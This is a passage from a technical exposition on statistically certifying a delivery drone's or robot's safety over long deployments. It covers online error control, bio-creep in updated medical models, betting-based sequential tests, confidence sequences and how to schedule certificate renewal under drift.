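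The promises differ enormously over a long deployment. For daily renewal and a level of 1%, the table shows the length of a zero-failure test at ε = 0.05 and the expected number of wrong certificates that each promise permits:

| Promise | Flights per test | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One budget, split equally over 50 years | 282 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
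| New budget every year | 205 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Moving one-year window | 205 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| At most 1% of certificates wrong | 90 | 3.65 | 36.5 | 183 |

The last row assumes that nearly every test ends in a certificate. With 77 more flights per test, the operator can replace the yearly promise with one that covers fifty years. A weaker promise makes more sense if drift leaves too few flights for the longer test, or if a wrong certificate does limited harm before the next renewal.

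A limit on the proportion of wrong certificates also weakens safety, because it allows several wrong certificates in quick succession after a long run of correct ones. Suppose f = 1% and a good drone has earned 300 certificates at very strict levels. The rule then allows the operator to use error levels that add up to almost 3. After a bad repair, the operator could ask for only 14 clean flights a day, a test that a drone with V just above 0.05 passes 49% of the time. Six such days would produce nearly three wrong certificates on average without breaking the rule. Ramdas and colleagues use the term "piggybacking" for a string of bad decisions that relies on error budget from earlier successes.

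One proposed remedy is a decaying memory, which gives past decisions less weight as time passes so that old successes can't offset new errors forever. After alpha-death, a procedure can also pause and resume testing once its old decisions have lost most of their weight. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) applies decaying memory to monitoring that never ends and derives rules whose error levels don't shrink to zero. The guarantee then mainly covers the recent past, which is too weak for a drone operator who cares equally about a wrong certificate in year 2 and in year 40.

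Xu and Ramdas offer a different, stronger guarantee. Their SupLORD algorithm limits the probability that the proportion of false rejections ever exceeds a threshold once a chosen number of rejections has been made. Their experiments used a threshold of 15% and a permitted probability of 5%. For certificates, this would make a high proportion of errors unlikely at any point after that number, but it would still allow many individual errors.

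### Bio-creep in medical software

Feng and colleagues examined such promises in a 2019 study of a developer who keeps updating a medical prediction model. The FDA had proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates automatically under a plan approved in advance. If each new version may be slightly worse than the last, a long series of acceptable updates can lead to a much worse product. Drug researchers call this danger bio-creep.

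In the simulations, a model had to classify patients correctly in two respects: sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved on one measure and lost no more than 0.05 on the other. The study compared six policies:

- Fixed keeps the first model forever.
- Blind approves everything.
- Baseline compares each update with the original model, at a 5% error level.
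- Reset compares it with the latest approved model, also at 5%.
- The bad approval count policy compares it with every earlier approved model and limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points.
- The bad approval ratio policy limits a ratio instead and earns new budget when a model clearly beats the best one so far.

Within each comparison, the count policy tests against the oldest model first and uses the full error level at every step until one test fails. This is fixed-sequence testing again, and the proof uses the fact that a false rejection can occur only if the first true null hypothesis is rejected. The ratio policy does not reward ordinary approvals, because otherwise a developer could gain budget by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

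The table shows sensitivities, averaged over 50 runs of each simulation. The specificities followed the same pattern.

| Policy | Final, models slowly deteriorate | Final, models improve and decline in turn | Average over time, models learn from growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Blind | uninformative | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
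| Bad approval count | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| Bad approval ratio | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

Reset allowed bio-creep in the first simulation, where each proposed model lost 0.025 on one measure and gained half as much on the other. Baseline made 6.3 bad approvals in its worst window in the second simulation, because models that had declined from their peak could still beat the original. The two policies with error control avoided both problems but took longer to approve good updates, as the last column shows. All the updating policies still ended that simulation with a sensitivity of at least 0.95.

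These two policies offer a modest guarantee. A limit of 0.2 per window permits about 2.7 bad approvals in total over the 200 time points of the first simulation. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

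A drone's operator has an easier task than someone updating a medical model if V is far below ε. Medical updates often improve a model by only a few percentage points, so tests with small error levels will miss many of them. With V = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the drone can pass even at very small error levels. Each controller is also certified against a fixed limit, not against the previous controller. This prevents bio-creep, but a form of it returns if the operator raises ε whenever the budget shares become too small for 500 flights.

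The policies with error control did worst under drift. When the ranking of the models changed over time, the bad approval count policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating. The policy had approved models that looked better only at certain times. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) explains that these tests control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. The drone's recovery rules avoid this restriction by testing each controller on new flights under current conditions, and each certificate covers only those conditions.

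Feng proposes a policy that can decline to predict, at a known penalty. If the distribution moves by a limited amount at each step, the average risk over the deployment stays below that penalty plus a chosen margin. For the drone, declining would mean staying on the ground. The guarantee limits the average harm, not the number of errors, so the operator could tolerate some bad approvals. The operator could not use it to tell whether the drone was safe on any particular day.

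## Testing continuously instead of issuing separate certificates

The rules so far treat each attempt at a certificate as a separate test that ends in a pass or a refusal. If a test permits five failures in 500 flights and the drone has six, the operator can't fly another hundred and check again without using more of the budget, because the second check gives a bad drone another chance to pass. An operator who keeps checking one unchanged claim, such as "V is below 0.05 for this controller", can use sequential statistics instead. The operator leaves the test open, adds the result of each flight, and may issue the certificate at any moment. A single share of the budget covers all the checks.

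### Evidence that the operator can check after every flight

The null hypothesis is that the drone fails with probability at least ε on every flight, given everything that happened before. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against that hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the e-value reaches 1/β with probability at most β, so an e-value of 20 justifies rejecting the hypothesis at β = 0.05.

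To collect evidence flight by flight, start with E₀ = 1 and multiply by a factor after each flight. The factor should exceed 1 after a success, fall below 1 after a failure, and average exactly 1 if the failure probability is exactly ε. Write the factor for a success as 1 + λε, where λ is a positive number that sets the size of the steps, and the factor for a failure as b. The condition

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1+\lambda\varepsilon)+\varepsilon b=1$$

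then gives b = 1 − λ(1 − ε). With Z = 1 for a failure and Z = 0 for a success, one formula covers both cases:

$$E_t=E_{t-1}\,\bigl[1+\lambda(\varepsilon-Z_t)\bigr].$$

If the drone's failure probability on this flight is V_t, the expected factor is 1 + λ(ε − V_t), which is at most 1 whenever V_t is at least ε. λ must be at most 1/(1 − ε) so that E_t cannot become negative after a failure.

A test supermartingale is a process like this one: it starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, is never expected to grow. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe such a process as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis, with λ setting the stake. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, and the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

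$$\Pr\bigl(E_t\ge 1/\beta\ \text{for some } t\bigr)\le\beta.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/β, or after n flights if it hasn't. No stopping rule makes unfavourable bets profitable on average, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Every history that reaches the threshold ends with at least 1/β, so these histories have a total probability of at most β. This bound holds for every n. Each history is counted only once, at its first crossing, so checking more often doesn't raise the bound.

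Trakas and colleagues give an example with ε = 0.1, β = 0.05 and λ = 1/2. Each success multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. The evidence reaches the threshold of 20 after 62 successes in a row, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6.

With the largest permitted λ, 1/(1 − ε), the evidence reaches 1/β in fewer flights. Each success multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − ε), or 1.11, so 29 successes are enough. But a single failure reduces the evidence to zero permanently. After N flights without a failure, the evidence is (1 − ε)^(−N), which reaches 1/β exactly when (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the same condition as in the zero-failure test.

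Watching the flight log for any run of 270 clean flights amounts to starting a new zero-failure test after every failure. With V just above 0.05, that means about 1,825 tests in ten years, and their error probabilities add up to the 0.0018 calculated earlier. Checking the log repeatedly during one test doesn't raise that test's error probability, but each restart is a new test and needs its own share of the confidence budget.

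### Choosing how much to bet

A smaller λ makes the test slower on a perfect record and more forgiving of failures. Trakas and colleagues show that, for a drone whose true violation probability is V, the logarithm of the evidence grows fastest on average with

$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon-V}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

They also bound the average time to a certificate. For the drone with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, their formulas give:

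| V for which λ is best | λ | Flights needed with no failures | Extra flights per failure | Average flights to a certificate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 270 | no recovery | 270 |
| 0.001 | 1.03 | 275 | 79 | 299 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 335 | 40 | 560 |
| 0.03 | 0.42 | 664 | 26 | 2,833 |

If λ is reduced from 1.05 to 1.03, a very safe drone needs five more flights, but a failure then delays the certificate instead of ruling it out. The drone with V = 0.01 passed the 270-flight test only 6.6% of the time. With λ = 0.84, it needs at most 560 flights on average, and it is certain to get its certificate eventually if conditions don't change. Any single attempt can take much longer than the average.

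The operator doesn't know V in advance, but can choose the stake for each flight using only the results of earlier flights. A simpler solution is to run several values of λ side by side and average their evidence. The average is also a test supermartingale, and with five values it is at least one fifth of the best process. At worst, the best process must therefore reach five times the original threshold, which takes about 39 more clean flights with λ = 0.84.

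If a drone is unsafe, the test usually never ends, because the evidence never reaches the threshold. An operator who gives up and starts a new test has still used the first test's share of the confidence budget.

### Confidence sequences

The same method can bound V instead of testing it against one limit. A confidence sequence gives a bound after each flight, and with probability at least 1 − β all of these bounds are correct. To construct one for a constant V, the operator tests every possible risk level on the same flights with the same λ, and reports the lowest level rejected so far. Evidence against a lower level is never stronger than evidence against a higher one, so the reported bound can be too low only if the test at level V rejects, which happens with probability at most β.

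A bound that closes in on V has to become stricter as data accumulate, and this does carry a cost for repeated looks. At one planned look after t independent flights, Hoeffding's inequality puts V at no more than the observed failure rate plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2t}},$$

with an error probability of at most β. To recompute the bound after every flight, the operator could use a union bound with exponent 2, which adds 2 ln t + 0.5 to ln(1/β). But consecutive looks share nearly all their data. It is cheaper to group the flights into blocks, each ending 10% later than the last, and to use one inequality that covers every flight in a block. The number of blocks grows only with ln t, so the penalty for dividing β among them grows with ln ln t, the iterated logarithm.

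For β = 10⁻⁶ and ten years of flights, or t = 36,500, the allowance above the observed failure rate is:

| When the bound has to hold | Allowance |
|---|---|
| At this one planned look | 0.014 |
| After every flight, by blocks | 0.019 |
| After every flight, by a union bound over flights | 0.022 |

By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed failure rate over t independent flights repeatedly deviates from the true rate V by about √(2V(1 − V) ln ln t / t), however long the record grows. Any method whose bounds shrink faster than this will eventually give a wrong bound.

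Making no correction for repeated checks is worse than correcting too much. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated coin tosses with a success probability of 0.6 and computed lower bounds on that probability with a permitted error of 10%. They compared the ordinary normal approximation, which is meant for a single look, with a confidence sequence based on betting. When they checked each simulated data set once, at a sample size fixed in advance, both methods stayed within the 10% limit. They then simulated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tosses and recomputed the bounds as the data came in. The share of sequences in which the normal bound had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%, while the share for the betting bound stayed within the limit.

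They also tried to repair the normal bound by dividing the 10% among the looks. When they looked after every 25 tosses and halved the share each time, the bound stopped improving as data accumulated. Shares with exponent 2 worked better, but the betting bound was tighter at every sample size they tried. When they looked after every toss, the corrected normal bound was much more conservative than the betting bound.

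### What a rejection means when conditions drift

Ville's inequality holds for any drift and any dependence between flights, but the null hypothesis is that V was at least ε on every flight so far. Rejecting it shows only that V was below ε on at least one flight.

Suppose the drone completes 250 clean flights in calm weather before stronger winds raise V to 0.1. It still has a 12% chance of completing the next 20 flights without a failure and passing the 270-flight test. The certificate would then describe the calm weather, and it would not count as an error under Ville's inequality. Trakas and colleagues show the same weakness in simulated stock prices, where a failure is a daily loss above a chosen margin and the permitted risk is 5%. Their test certified a margin of 2.3% on day 725, when the risk was below 5%, but the risk later rose above 5% again.

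For a single claim tested with a fixed λ below the maximum, one can prove a little more. Divide each factor by its expected value given the past:

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1+\lambda(\varepsilon-Z_i)}{1+\lambda(\varepsilon-V_i)}.$$

This process starts at 1 and is never expected to grow, whatever the values of V_i, so it stays below 1/β forever with probability at least 1 − β. If the evidence E_t reaches 1/β while this process is below 1/β, the product of the denominators must be greater than 1. A product of t positive numbers is at most the t-th power of their average, so the average denominator is also greater than 1. The average of V₁, …, V_t is therefore below ε.

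Podkopaev and Ramdas track such an average, which they call the running risk. This average can hide a recent change. If V was 0.01 for 900 flights and 0.2 for the last 100, the average is 0.029, although the drone is now four times as risky as ε = 0.05 allows. To bound the present V, the operator has to add an allowance for drift. The drone with V = 0.01 may need 560 flights, which take 56 days at ten flights a day. By the end, the flights are about 28 days old on average. With ρ = 0.001 per day, the allowance is 0.028, so the certificate shows that the present V is at most 0.078.

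Reversing the bets gives an alarm. With the factor 1 + λ(Z − ε), the evidence grows when failures are more frequent than ε allows, and if V never exceeds ε, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most β. Podkopaev and Ramdas use continuous testing mainly for such alarms, though they build theirs from confidence bounds. Their alarm goes off when a lower bound on the running risk in service exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance, and each bound gets half of the error budget. For a network that reads handwritten digits, most of the image distortions they tried were harmless by this measure. Only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye.

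The alarm used by Timans and colleagues monitors the risk at each moment instead of the average risk, and it allows the distribution to shift in any way at any time. In one experiment, a classifier had to flag images unlike those it was trained on, and the share of such images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. An uncorrected running average of the errors raised many false alarms. The betting tests kept false alarms within the permitted 10%, but took longer to respond. On satellite images from later years and on readings from an ageing ship's turbine, the multiplicative test responded fastest among the methods that control false alarms.

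Because of the delay, an operator can't treat the absence of an alarm as a certificate that V is below ε. The guarantee only limits how often false alarms occur. Timans and colleagues note that reversing the hypotheses can certify a low risk, but that the result holds for the future only if the distribution never changes. They suggest that stronger statements about the future would require limits on the shift, such as a bound on its rate of growth.

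### Certifying a robot's safety margin as it moves

The method of Trakas and colleagues (October 2026) assumes such a limit and issues certificates that a controller can use at once. Their robot has an approximate model of its own motion. A barrier function h measures how safe a state is, and h is at least zero as long as the robot is in its safe set. At every step, the controller chooses an input for which

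$$h(\text{predicted next state})-c\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,h(\text{present state}),$$

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that limits how quickly h may fall, and c is a margin for errors in the model. The barrier loss Y is the amount by which the true h at the next step falls short of the prediction. If Y is at most c, the inequality also holds for the real robot without the margin, and the robot stays in its safe set. A large margin keeps the robot far from obstacles and slows it down, so the aim is to use the smallest margin whose risk is acceptable.

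For a margin c, a failure is a step at which Y exceeds c, and the risk p_t(c) is the probability of a failure at step t given everything observed before it. The choice of margin affects how the robot moves, which affects the losses it records, so the data are neither independent nor from one distribution. A test supermartingale can still be used because it requires only the failure probability at each step given the past.

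The method tests several candidate margins at once, seven in the experiments. It doesn't need a union bound because the candidates have a natural order. A loss that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so a larger margin always has at least as much evidence in its favour and at most as much risk. A union bound would give each of the seven candidates a seventh of β. At β = 0.2, this would raise the threshold from 5 to 35 and more than double its logarithm.

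The proof follows the largest candidate whose risk has never been below the tested level. Over time, this candidate can only stay the same or be replaced by a smaller one. While it stays the same, its evidence is not expected to grow, and switching to a smaller candidate can't increase the evidence. The current candidate's evidence therefore forms a single test supermartingale. If the method wrongly certifies any margin, the current candidate has at least as much evidence as that margin, so the supermartingale must have reached 1/β. Ville's inequality then bounds the chance of any wrong certificate by β, however many candidates there are.

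A certificate still refers to some moment in the past, so the method adds a buffer. Let ε be the highest risk the controller may accept and ε′ a stricter level that the tests use. A certificate shows that p_s(c) was below ε′ at some step s of its test. The method then assumes a known bound on how much the risk can have grown since:

$$p_t(c)\le p_s(c)+L_x\lVert x_t-x_s\rVert+L_u\lVert u_t-u_s\rVert+\Delta_t.$$

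The first two added terms allow for changes in the robot's state x and its input u, with known constants L_x and L_u. The last term allows for drift in the disturbances, for example ρ times the number of steps since s. Because s is unknown, the controller uses the largest total growth over all steps of the test. It may use the margin only if this growth is at most ε − ε′, which keeps the present risk at or below ε. At each step it chooses the smallest margin that meets this condition. If none does, it uses a large margin known to be safe.

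Certificates go out of date, so the method starts new tests for all candidates every K steps and lets unfinished tests continue on the same observations. Test r gets the share β_r of the logarithmic schedule. A 54-second maze run has about 270 steps, so with K = 50 the robot starts six tests and uses six shares. The controller can check all seven candidates after every step without using more shares.

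The main guarantee, Theorem 3, covers the margin c_t that the controller actually uses:

$$\Pr\bigl(p_t(c_t)\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } t\bigr)\ge1-\beta.$$

For each test r, the argument about ordered candidates limits the chance of a wrong certificate to β_r. By the union bound, the chance that any certificate is wrong is at most β. If none is wrong, the buffer keeps the risk of every certified margin within ε, and the fallback covers the remaining steps.

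### The maze experiment

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to cross a maze of walls and cones. Random displacements pushed the robot off its predicted path, and their typical size changed over time. They ran 200 simulations per setting with a risk limit of ε = 0.30 and compared versions of the method that use different bounds on the growth of risk. The simplest version applies the same constants to every margin, while the tightest uses the geometry of nearby obstacles and the specific margin.

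They also ran two established methods that adjust the margin as the robot moves. Quantile tracking raises the margin after a failure and lowers it otherwise. Adaptive conformal inference sets the margin from recent losses and corrects itself when failures are too frequent or too rare. Both target a long-run failure rate of 30% of steps but don't limit the risk at any one step. The certified versions in the table use ε′ = 0.25, β = 0.20 and K = 50.

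| Method | Runs in which the risk exceeded 0.30 at some step | Mean margin, as a share of the fallback | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback margin throughout | 0% | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Certified, simplest growth bound | 0% | 0.97 | 0.1% |
| Certified, tightest growth bound | 0% | 0.52 | 7.4% |
| Quantile tracking | 65.5% | 0.50 | 8.0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 99.5% | 0.22 | 15.8% |

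The tightest certified version used nearly the same average margin as quantile tracking and finished almost as quickly, in 51.3 seconds compared with 51.2. With the fallback alone, the robot took 54.4 seconds. The highest risk in a run averaged 0.20 for the certified version and 0.34 for quantile tracking. Quantile tracking guarantees only a long-run average, so exceeding 0.30 at some steps doesn't violate its guarantee. But a robot can meet that average and still be at high risk in a particular corner of the maze.

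The simplest version hardly improves on the fallback. Its bound on the growth of risk is so cautious that the controller can seldom use the certificates it has. The other settings, all with ε = 0.30, show how the parameters interact:

| ε′ | β | K | Mean margin, simplest bound | Mean margin, tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
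| 0.20 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Lowering ε′ from 0.25 to 0.20 makes certificates harder to obtain but doubles the buffer. The change helps the simplest version, which lacks usable certificates, but hurts the tightest version, which has plenty of them.

No certified version exceeded the risk limit in these five settings, or in the same five in a second environment, a corridor with cones. Some maze runs with ε′ = 0.20 included a wrong certificate, for a margin whose risk had never been below 0.20, but the margins in use still had risks within 0.30. With no violations in 200 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. The results are consistent with values of β between 2.5% and 20%, but the experiment could not test a β of 10⁻⁶.

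### The fallback and the drift bound

Theorem 3 requires a fallback margin and a bound on how fast the risk can grow, both known in advance. The margin must always exceed the model's error and still leave the controller a permissible input. In the simulations, the margin and the bound were correct by construction, because the controller was given the largest possible displacement, the fact that every direction was equally likely, and a valid limit on how fast the distribution of sizes could change.

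Trakas and colleagues also repeated the maze runs with a drift bound ten times larger, 0.005 per step instead of 0.0005, and disturbances that changed correspondingly faster. They used ε′ = 0.20 and an intermediate version of the growth bound. The mean margin rose from 0.62 of the fallback to 1.00, so the certificates were practically useless. At this drift bound, the buffer of 0.10 lasts only 20 steps from the start of a test. Even with no failures, the first test needs 18 steps to certify a margin, and the second, with its smaller share, needs 26. From the second test on, the buffer therefore runs out before the test can certify a margin.

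Leaving out the allowance for growth restores the smaller margins but loses the guarantee. At the lower drift bound, the risk exceeded the limit in 5.5% of maze runs and 16% of corridor runs. At the higher bound, it did so in 12% and 20%. With half the calculated allowance, the risk never exceeded the limit in these cases, which suggests that the bounds are conservative in these simulations, though a designer can't count on that elsewhere.

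For the delivery drone, the fallback would have to be cautious flight, because a drone on the ground is safe but collects no evidence. The drift bound also determines whether the method is useful to the operator. Suppose the limit is ε = 0.05, the tests use ε′ = 0.03, and the drift bound ρ is 0.001 per day. The buffer of 0.02 then lasts at most 20 days from the start of a test. At β = 10⁻⁶, a test at the stricter level needs at least 454 flights, and a fleet that makes ten flights a day would need more than six weeks to complete them. A fleet with 500 flights a day can finish in one day and use the certificate for almost three weeks.

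## Renewal by calendar or by drift

An operator who can draw fresh scenarios at any time still has to decide when to renew. The operator can renew by calendar, for example on the first of every month, or by drift, once conditions have moved so far that the old certificate no longer covers them. To compare the two, the operator needs to know how long a certificate lasts.

### The lifetime of a certificate

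Let ε̄ be the highest violation probability that the operator tolerates at any moment. With the drift rate ρ now measured per hour, a correct certificate at a lower level ε guarantees only V ≤ ε + ρa at age a. It expires when this sum reaches ε̄, so its lifetime is

$$L=\frac{\bar\varepsilon-\varepsilon}{\rho}.$$

With ε̄ = 0.10, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the drone's certificate lasts 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months. With ρ = 10⁻⁴, it lasts 500 hours, about three weeks. (The rate of 0.001 per day in earlier examples lies between the two, at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.)

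### Half the tolerance for sampling, half for drift

A stricter certificate lasts longer but needs more scenarios. Over a deployment of T hours, the operator needs about K = ρT/(ε̄ − ε) certificates. With an equal split of the budget, each takes roughly ln(K/β)/ε scenarios in a zero-failure test. The total is therefore about

$$\frac{\rho T\,\ln(K/\beta)}{\varepsilon\,(\bar\varepsilon-\varepsilon)}.$$

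K also depends on ε, but this makes little difference inside the logarithm. The operator should therefore choose ε = ε̄/2, which maximizes ε(ε̄ − ε) and splits the tolerance equally between sampling and drift. The total becomes 4ρT ln(K/β)/ε̄², so it grows in proportion to the drift rate, and halving the tolerance roughly quadruples it.

The operator doesn't have to hit the optimum exactly. If a fraction x of the tolerance goes to sampling, the total is 1/(4x(1 − x)) times the minimum. This factor is 1.04 at x = 0.4 or 0.6, 1.33 at 0.25 or 0.75, and 2.8 at 0.9.

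The logarithm shifts the optimum slightly. For ten years at ρ = 10⁻⁵ and a total β of 10⁻⁶, the even split needs 18 certificates of 326 scenarios each, or 5,868 scenarios in total. A numerical search shows that 17 certificates of 336 scenarios each at ε = 0.048 would also be enough, which reduces the total by less than 3%.

These totals assume a simulator that supplies scenarios of present conditions at once. A fleet has to collect them, and they age in the meantime. If the fleet makes f flights per hour and the test uses the latest N, the flights are N/(2f) hours old on average. A pass then supports a risk level of about

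$$\frac{\ln(1/\beta_k)}{N}+\frac{\rho N}{2f}.$$

More flights reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, so again half goes to sampling and half to drift. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) addresses a similar tradeoff in another branch of optimization under uncertainty, giving past observations different weights to balance statistical variance against the drift that old data bring in. However, its guarantees suffer from the curse of dimensionality because they concern the whole distribution of the uncertainty, whereas the zero-failure test concerns only one probability.

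For ten flights a day, ρ = 10⁻⁴ and 176 certificates, the best window is about 400 flights, and the lowest level the test can support is about 0.094. The certificate would expire about 55 hours after issue, but the next 400 flights take forty days. Overlapping windows would allow renewal every 48 hours, but that requires 1,825 certificates, and each one's smaller share of β raises the lowest level to 0.0999, almost the full tolerance of 0.10. This fleet can't keep that tolerance at that drift rate, so the comparisons below assume a simulator.

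### Ten years under each rule

The table compares renewal at expiry with monthly renewal, where a month is 730 hours. Every certificate has ε = 0.05, and a total β of 10⁻⁶ is split equally among the certificates.

| Drift rate per hour | Renewal | Certificates | Scenarios each | Total | Highest guaranteed bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | at expiry, every 5,000 hours | 18 | 326 | 5,868 | 0.10 |
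| 10⁻⁵ | monthly | 120 | 363 | 43,560 | 0.057 |
| 10⁻⁴ | at expiry, every 500 hours | 176 | 371 | 65,296 | 0.10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | monthly | 120 | 363 | 43,560 | 0.123 |

At the slower rate, the monthly calendar uses more than seven times as many scenarios as necessary. At the faster rate it uses fewer, but each certificate expires after 500 hours. For the remaining 230 hours of the month, the guarantee exceeds the tolerance and rises to about 0.12. The operator has no valid certificate for those hours, though the drone may still be safe.

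Stricter certificates can close the gap in a monthly calendar. To last 730 hours at ρ = 10⁻⁴, each certificate needs ε = 0.027. That takes 680 scenarios per certificate, or 81,600 over ten years, which is 25% more than renewal at expiry. At the slower rate, ε = 0.093 would be enough, and the total would fall to 23,040.

Choosing a fixed renewal interval means assuming a limit on drift, even if nobody states it. A monthly renewal at ε = 0.05 keeps the drone within 0.10 only if the drift rate ρ is at most 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

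### What a calendar has in its favour

With a fixed calendar, the operator knows in advance how many certificates there will be. The operator can therefore split β equally among them, which is the most efficient division, and doesn't need to reserve any for unexpected renewals. Because the dates and shares don't depend on the flight log, the union bound holds even if the tests share some flights.

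Calendar renewal is easy to audit because an inspector can count the certificates, check their dates and add up their shares of the confidence budget. Under a drift rule, the inspector would also have to check whether the operator measured the drift correctly and made every renewal it required.

Frequent renewal also limits the damage when the drift model is wrong. Suppose the operator believes that ρ is 10⁻⁵, but it is actually 3 × 10⁻⁵. With certificates meant to last 5,000 hours, V can then reach 0.20 before the next renewal, twice the tolerance. With monthly renewal it can reach only 0.072. This protection comes from the short interval, which requires 37,692 additional scenarios. A drift rule with an equally cautious value of ρ would protect just as well.

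### What following the drift has in its favour

If the drift rate ρ varies, a certificate expires when the accumulated drift reaches ε̄ − ε. Suppose ρ is 10⁻⁵ for eleven months of the year and 10⁻⁴ during one stormy month. The drift bound then adds up to 1.53 over ten years, so 31 certificates at ε = 0.05 are enough. The operator may not know the count in advance, but knows that it can't exceed 176, the count if every month were stormy. With β divided by 176, each certificate takes 371 scenarios, and the total is 11,501. Renewing at a fixed interval short enough for the stormy month would take all 176 certificates and 65,296 scenarios.

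The operator can get part of this gain without monitoring the drift. If the storms come every November, the operator can fix 31 suitable dates in advance and keep the advantages of a calendar. Renewing by drift makes a difference when the periods of fast drift are unpredictable.

An operator who measures conditions instead of elapsed time can also reuse an old certificate when conditions return. In the robot method of Trakas and colleagues, for example, the allowance for growing risk depends partly on how far the robot's state is from its states during the test. A certificate that was unusable in one corner of the maze can become usable again when the robot returns to a place similar to those in the test, provided the disturbances have not drifted too far. Likewise, a drone certificate from last spring could be valid this spring if the winds were close enough to last spring's, even though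 the bound ε + ρa would have ruled it out months ago.

The measure of drift can also be less strict than total variation distance, which covers every possible event. Feng, for instance, bounds only the largest change in average loss across the medical models a developer might submit. The drone's operator likewise needs to bound only the change in V for the controllers that might be in service. The certificate then lasts longer if winds change in ways that hardly affect whether the drone leaves its corridor.

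### Abrupt jumps

A repair that leaves a rotor slightly bent changes V from one flight to the next, and a rate per hour describes such a change poorly. In *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments*, Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022) use a more flexible description that they call a variation budget, a known function that limits how far the distribution can move within any given number of periods. It can represent gradual drift, large but infrequent changes, or both.

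Suppose that, in addition to gradual drift at rate ρ, jumps move the drone's distribution by at most J in total during the life of a certificate. The lifetime becomes (ε̄ − ε − J)/ρ, and the best level is ε = (ε̄ − J)/2. With J = 0.02 and ρ = 10⁻⁵, the operator certifies at 0.04 and renews every 4,000 hours. This takes 22 certificates of 415 scenarios each, or 9,130 scenarios in total, 56% more than without jumps. As J approaches 0.10, the number of scenarios needed grows without limit. If J could exceed 0.10, no certificate would stay within the tolerance through a jump, and the operator could only try to renew quickly afterwards.

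If a jump exceeds the allowance, a drone on calendar renewal stays exposed until the next renewal date. For a jump at a random time, the exposure lasts half the interval on average, which is 365 hours with monthly renewal and 2,500 hours with certificates that last 5,000 hours. A drift rule helps only if it detects the jump. An operator who just multiplies an assumed ρ by the elapsed time is in practice renewing by calendar.

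### A drift bound that has to be estimated

So far we have taken ρ as given. If the operator estimates it from data, the estimate can be too low, so part of β must be reserved for that error. Reserving half of β for the drift bound adds only 14 scenarios to each of the 18 certificates, but estimating the drift takes far more data. To bound the change in V between two dates to within 0.02, the operator could estimate V at each date with a one-sided error of 0.01. If the two estimates share half of β = 10⁻⁶, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 76,000 flights at each date, compared with 5,868 scenarios for all ten years of certificates.

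Estimating ρ from test flights would also make little sense, since 76,000 flights at the later date would show directly whether V was below 0.10. An estimate of ρ is useful only if it comes from something cheaper than test flights, such as weather records, and the operator then needs an argument that links the weather to V. Any data describe past drift, so the assumption that drift will be no faster next year has no statistical guarantee, however much of β the operator sets aside for it.

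### Measuring how far conditions move

Total variation distance can exaggerate a harmless change. If winds always stay within a narrow range, a shift of a few centimetres per second in every gust can bring this distance close to 1, even though the shift would barely affect the drone. The 1-Wasserstein distance stays small in this case because it is the smallest average distance by which one has to move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other.

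*Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment* (Shukla, Zhang and Xie, 2024) uses this distance to extend scenario programs to scenarios drawn from changing distributions. Yan and colleagues had already done this for a related method that can ignore a chosen fraction of the sampled constraints. Shukla and colleagues object that ignoring constraints can make the problem non-convex and hard to solve, so their programs require the design to satisfy every scenario.

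Both methods also require the design to work for all conditions within a radius r of a scenario. Suppose the present distribution lies within Wasserstein distance w of the one that produced an old scenario. One can then pair old and new conditions so that they are at most w apart on average. By Markov's inequality, a pair is more than r apart with probability at most w/r. In all other pairs, a design that works everywhere within r of the old condition also works for the new one. Hence

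$$V_{\text{now}}\le V_{\text{old}}^{(r)}+\frac{w}{r},$$

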